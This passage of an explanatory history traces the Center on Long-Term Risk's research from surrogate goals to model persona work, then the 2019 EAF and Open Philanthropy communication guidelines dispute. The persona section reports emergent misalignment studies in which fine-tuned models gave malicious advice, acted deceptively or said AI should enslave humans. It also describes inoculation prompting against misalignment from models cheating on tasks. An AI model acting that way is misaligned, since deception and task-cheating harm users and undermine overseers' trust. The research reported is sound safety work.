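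After the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also posted the agenda on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs would help. The request is fair, since Oesterheld first had the idea ten years earlier. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR wrote that "very limited capacity" was holding back the work, and announced a four-week online course to find people who could do more of it.

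### From conflict to malice

Clifton's agenda left out malevolence, although its introduction listed hatred and sadism among other important sources of s-risk. Surrogate goals can't help against a sadist, because they depend on a threatener who wants the concession and would be just as willing to threaten to burn money. Someone who enjoys the suffering will insist on the real threat.

CLR made this connection fairly soon. In its overview, it noted that some AI systems might not want to avoid harmful conflict, or might value harming others for its own sake. Evolution may have favoured spite in humans because it deterred rivals or made threats more convincing, and training AI agents against each other might have a similar effect. In 2023, three of its researchers wrote about how to make AI systems less spiteful.

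The Center on Long-Term Risk's empirical researchers had concentrated on suffering caused by conflict. The *Model Persona Research Agenda* extends their research to motives for causing suffering outside conflict, such as spite, sadism and a taste for punishment. They use "persona" to mean a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in a language model, so that training it to show one trait may bring out the others.

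The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2025 paper on emergent misalignment by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues. Taylor (2025), in *Summer Update 2025*, names Warncke, of CLR, as one of the paper's lead authors. The researchers trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked about things unrelated to programming, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the group reported misaligned responses in as many as 50% of cases. The models also often behaved normally.

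When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The models seem to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. But the examples don't have to contain any obvious harm. In another experiment from CLR, a model trained only to express unpopular tastes in art and music gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

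Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reduced the effect by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removing it after training. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models learned from insecure code and two other harmful or odd datasets with almost no emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole.

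Inoculation has limits. Telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out the misalignment, and later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) found that inoculation can also weaken traits the trainers want. Still, CLR reports that Anthropic found it effective against the misalignment that results when models learn to cheat on their tasks.

None of this shows that a powerful AI would acquire a lasting wish to make others suffer. CLR acknowledged that it had no access to the systems it was worried about and that no particular path to catastrophe stood out. It chose to study personas partly because the results might be useful in many futures. CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argued that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both x-risks and s-risks, much as Clifton had argued that better bargaining would help almost everyone.

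In mid-2026 CLR decided to narrow this research to malevolent personas. Six of that year's summer fellows worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader s-risk strategy.

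## Did a funder shape what EAF could say?

Open Philanthropy tried to change how EAF wrote about the future, and it said so publicly when it gave EAF $1 million in July 2019. That spring, EAF had written communication guidelines that discouraged pessimism about the future, but both organisations declined to say whether the money depended on them.

The guidelines came out of an attempt to end a split among longtermists. Until 2018, by EAF's account, people worried about x-risks and people worried about s-risks had done little together, although both were often concerned with AI. EAF thought this was why its research got less attention than it could have. It visited other research groups and asked people outside its own camp for feedback. In response, it did less public advocacy for its moral views and more research, and it encouraged others who cared about s-risks to do the same.

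In March 2019, Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus wrote EAF's guidelines for people with suffering-focused views. Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism, wrote a second set in response, for longtermists with other values.

### What EAF asked of its own side

EAF was afraid that some reader might turn to violence. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, described three beliefs that are dangerous in combination:

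- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- A person should always do whatever looks best by their own calculation, even against common sense and the views of almost everyone else.
- It is good to take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

They called the combination NNT, for "negative future", "naive consequentialist unilateralism" and "taking ideas seriously". Someone who held all three might decide that human extinction would be good and try to cause it, or sabotage efforts to prevent it.

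EAF already argued against acting alone on one's own calculations, and taking ideas seriously is a core part of effective altruism. The remaining issue was pessimism about the future, which Vollmer and colleagues asked writers to promote less. They also asked writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall".

This is a lot to ask of people with suffering-focused views, who can easily consider a future bad even if most of it is happy. The guidelines did include the claim that most researchers working to reduce suffering expected the future to be very positive on empirical grounds. By that claim, the best case for working on s-risks rested on strong moral assumptions or on how few people did it.

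Vollmer and colleagues advised writers who still wanted to discuss these questions to go "beyond academic norms" and include some of the best arguments against their own position. Where appropriate, writers could add that many effective altruists accepted those arguments. The suggested reading included Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, in which he argued that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if humanity may survive for millions of years or longer.

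The advice covered writing from social media posts to scholarly publications. EAF advised writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader, take care with graphic descriptions of suffering, and consider sharing risky material privately. It also told them that it was working on a new definition of s-risks and asked them to get in touch before writing about the subject. It did not want anyone to lie, and if honesty and cooperation conflicted, it wanted writers to choose honesty.

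EAF thought much of this was worth doing even if it got nothing in return, because an attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. Such an attempt would also ruin the reputation of everyone with similar values and shut them out of work on AI alignment. But EAF also expected to get regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to talent and large donors in return.

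### What Beckstead asked of everyone else

Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked writers to acknowledge that the future might go badly even if humanity survives, for example because AI systems come into conflict, and not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that the existence of many flourishing generations would be very valuable, or that future lives will be good on average.

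The request that mattered most to EAF was to mention ways of reducing astronomical suffering, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit harm. Beckstead put this in bold but asked writers to do it only if they were comfortable with it and thought it might help, their audience was likely to be receptive, and they followed EAF's guidelines. He too put truth before cooperation, and he told writers not to treat ideas as more plausible than they thought they were.

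Beckstead's reading list includes Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay, in which they argue that preventing extinction could do more harm than good by some people's values. This is a little surprising, because EAF was now asking its own side to be very careful with such arguments.

The two documents contain almost the same section on violence. Both use robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause as an example of what effective altruists must never do, and lying to a charity's donors as an example of something wrong that the section doesn't cover because it isn't violent. EAF's version credits Beckstead with these examples, so he contributed at least that much to EAF's text.

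### The grant

Beckstead also investigated the grant to EAF, with his colleague Claire Zabel. Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for research and general operations. Spread evenly, the grant would cover about half of EAF's planned budget for 2020.

Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but that such speculative and suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It had therefore felt "ambivalent about EAF's work to date", although it liked some projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems".

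The page mentions neither set of guidelines. EAF's staff reviewed it before publication, so they presumably had no objection to its account of the grant.

### Knutsson's criticism

On 18 July 2019 Torges sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University who had worked at FRI and was still affiliated with it. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and acknowledged that EAF would now promote pessimism and s-risks less. In return, he expected more widely read texts to take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on material from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book about x-risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. Beckstead had also invited several people to EAF's research retreat in May.

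Knutsson criticised the arrangement to all four of EAF's authors, and on 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website. In an essay published on 16 October and later updated, Knutsson (2019) argued that the guidelines gave a funder hidden influence over academic debate. He understood them to be binding on people EAF employed or funded, but EAF was also asking university researchers to follow them. Readers would have no way of knowing that an organisation had encouraged the researchers to leave out some ideas and cite particular authors. He also wrote that someone had essentially told him he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

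One example was his own paper. *The World Destruction Argument* discusses the common objection that negative utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should only try to minimise suffering, would support destroying the world. Knutsson pointed out that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it would support killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. EAF's guidelines link to this paper, apparently as an example of writing that makes readers think of destroying the world.

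On 26 July, after a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. In September someone quoted the paper in a forum post, and Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a professor who had announced a seminar on whether extinction would be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges said, and Torges may only have warned the professor to write carefully.

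Torges also wanted to tell "Nick" that Knutsson's academic position made him uncomfortable about endorsing the guidelines. Torges mentioned that the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford had similar reservations. EAF had named seven organisations that Beckstead hoped to reach. Five endorsed his guidelines, including Open Philanthropy. The Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, also at Oxford, did not, although the latter's director, Nick Bostrom, endorsed the guidelines personally.

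Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Several of the people behind the guidelines had promoted utilitarian ideas, which can also be used to justify killing, and he suspected that they wanted to suppress views that competed with their own. Beckstead did warn about naive consequentialism in general. He asked writers to mention moral uncertainty and the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when many people could each take a drastic step alone, whoever most overestimates its benefits will take it. But he did not ask them to say less about how astronomically good the future could be, and a fanatic could use that belief to justify violence too.

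### Was the money conditional?

After publishing the essay, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy on 31 October and 5 November whether the grant was explicitly or implicitly conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced their content. A spokesman replied both times that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson sent similar questions to Torges at EAF on 2 and 5 November. Torges replied first that he couldn't share more, and then that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson.

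Knutsson's impression from a private conversation with an EAF manager was that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines, but he did not claim to have seen a written condition. EAF first wrote the guidelines about four months before the grant. Nobody has published when the two organisations began to discuss money, so it is unclear whether those discussions came first. Knutsson no longer had access to the July version of the guidelines, and EAF wouldn't give it to him. He thought EAF might have softened the language by September, after he complained.

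But EAF itself connected the guidelines with the money. The guidelines listed access to large donors among their expected benefits, and in December EAF wrote that it expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, including through Open Philanthropy's grant. Even without a formal condition, EAF had a financial reason to write more cautiously, because Open Philanthropy had concerns about how EAF communicated and the person investigating the grant was writing a matching set of guidelines.

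A funder may reasonably prefer grantees who communicate in a way it thinks is safe, and Open Philanthropy stated this preference openly. Knutsson's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because EAF asked people it did not pay to change what they published, including academic work, and the public could not read the guidelines.

Most replies were critical when someone shared Knutsson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One reader thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world, and objected that Knutsson had not given the people he accused a chance to reply. That objection is partly fair. His written questions about the grant came after the essay, but he had raised his criticism of the guidelines with EAF in July. Another reader thought it bad practice to publish confidential correspondence. Others defended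 parts of the essay, and one thought a shorter, better researched piece on the same themes could have been valuable. Knutsson reported that one philosopher had no opinion on the behind-the-scenes work and that another thought it sounded corrupt.

### An unequal exchange?

In December 2019, EAF described both sets of guidelines in its plans for 2020 and published the full texts. It admitted that it should have done so sooner, that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, and that some people in its network were unhappy with the result.

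A reader of the plans was pleased that s-risks would get more attention but thought the exchange was unequal. In the reader's view, Beckstead's side gave up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, since nearly everyone already agrees it would be terrible, while EAF's side had to weaken the case for its own moral views. The reader granted that this might still help s-risk research by attracting staff and donors, but thought it would be a loss for anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics. The reader suggested that perhaps two separate organisations should do the two jobs.

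Vollmer replied that the guidelines were fairly similar, because both asked people to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side. He thought balanced writing would win over more people in effective altruism anyway. He said EAF's recent workshops and early drafts had received far more engagement than its older writing on suffering-focused ethics, and that most of the people EAF had consulted were in favour.

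The reader accepted that the arrangement might be fair but still saw a difference. EAF asked its writers to present arguments against their own values, while Beckstead mainly asked for attention to practical concerns. The published texts support this, although Beckstead's request to flag disputed assumptions makes the difference somewhat smaller.

The reader then asked whether the restrictions would discourage someone from arguing that other work matters more than preventing extinction, or from advocating voluntary human extinction. Vollmer thought the first was fine. He said the second might inspire riskier writing and would depend a lot on framing and context.

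### The promised reassessment

EAF had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 and possibly drop it. That December, the Center on Long-Term Risk postponed the evaluation by a few months. According to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, it then talked to Open Philanthropy's staff and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. It had been unable to put as much work into the question as it wanted and planned a more thorough effort for 2022.

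By then CLR relied mainly on another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and wrote that it might be in serious difficulty without that support. CLR still kept the guidelines, which suggests it had reasons for them besides Open Philanthropy's money. But it published no assessment of their benefits and drawbacks, and Open Philanthropy was the only outside party it mentioned consulting.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* contains no result from the more thorough effort. CLR wrote that it was still careful in how it communicated about s-risks, which limited its outreach, and that drawing more attention to them could be harmful. Clifton did not mention the guidelines or a reassessment in the 2023 review. In 2026 CLR still listed Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, among its institutional donors.
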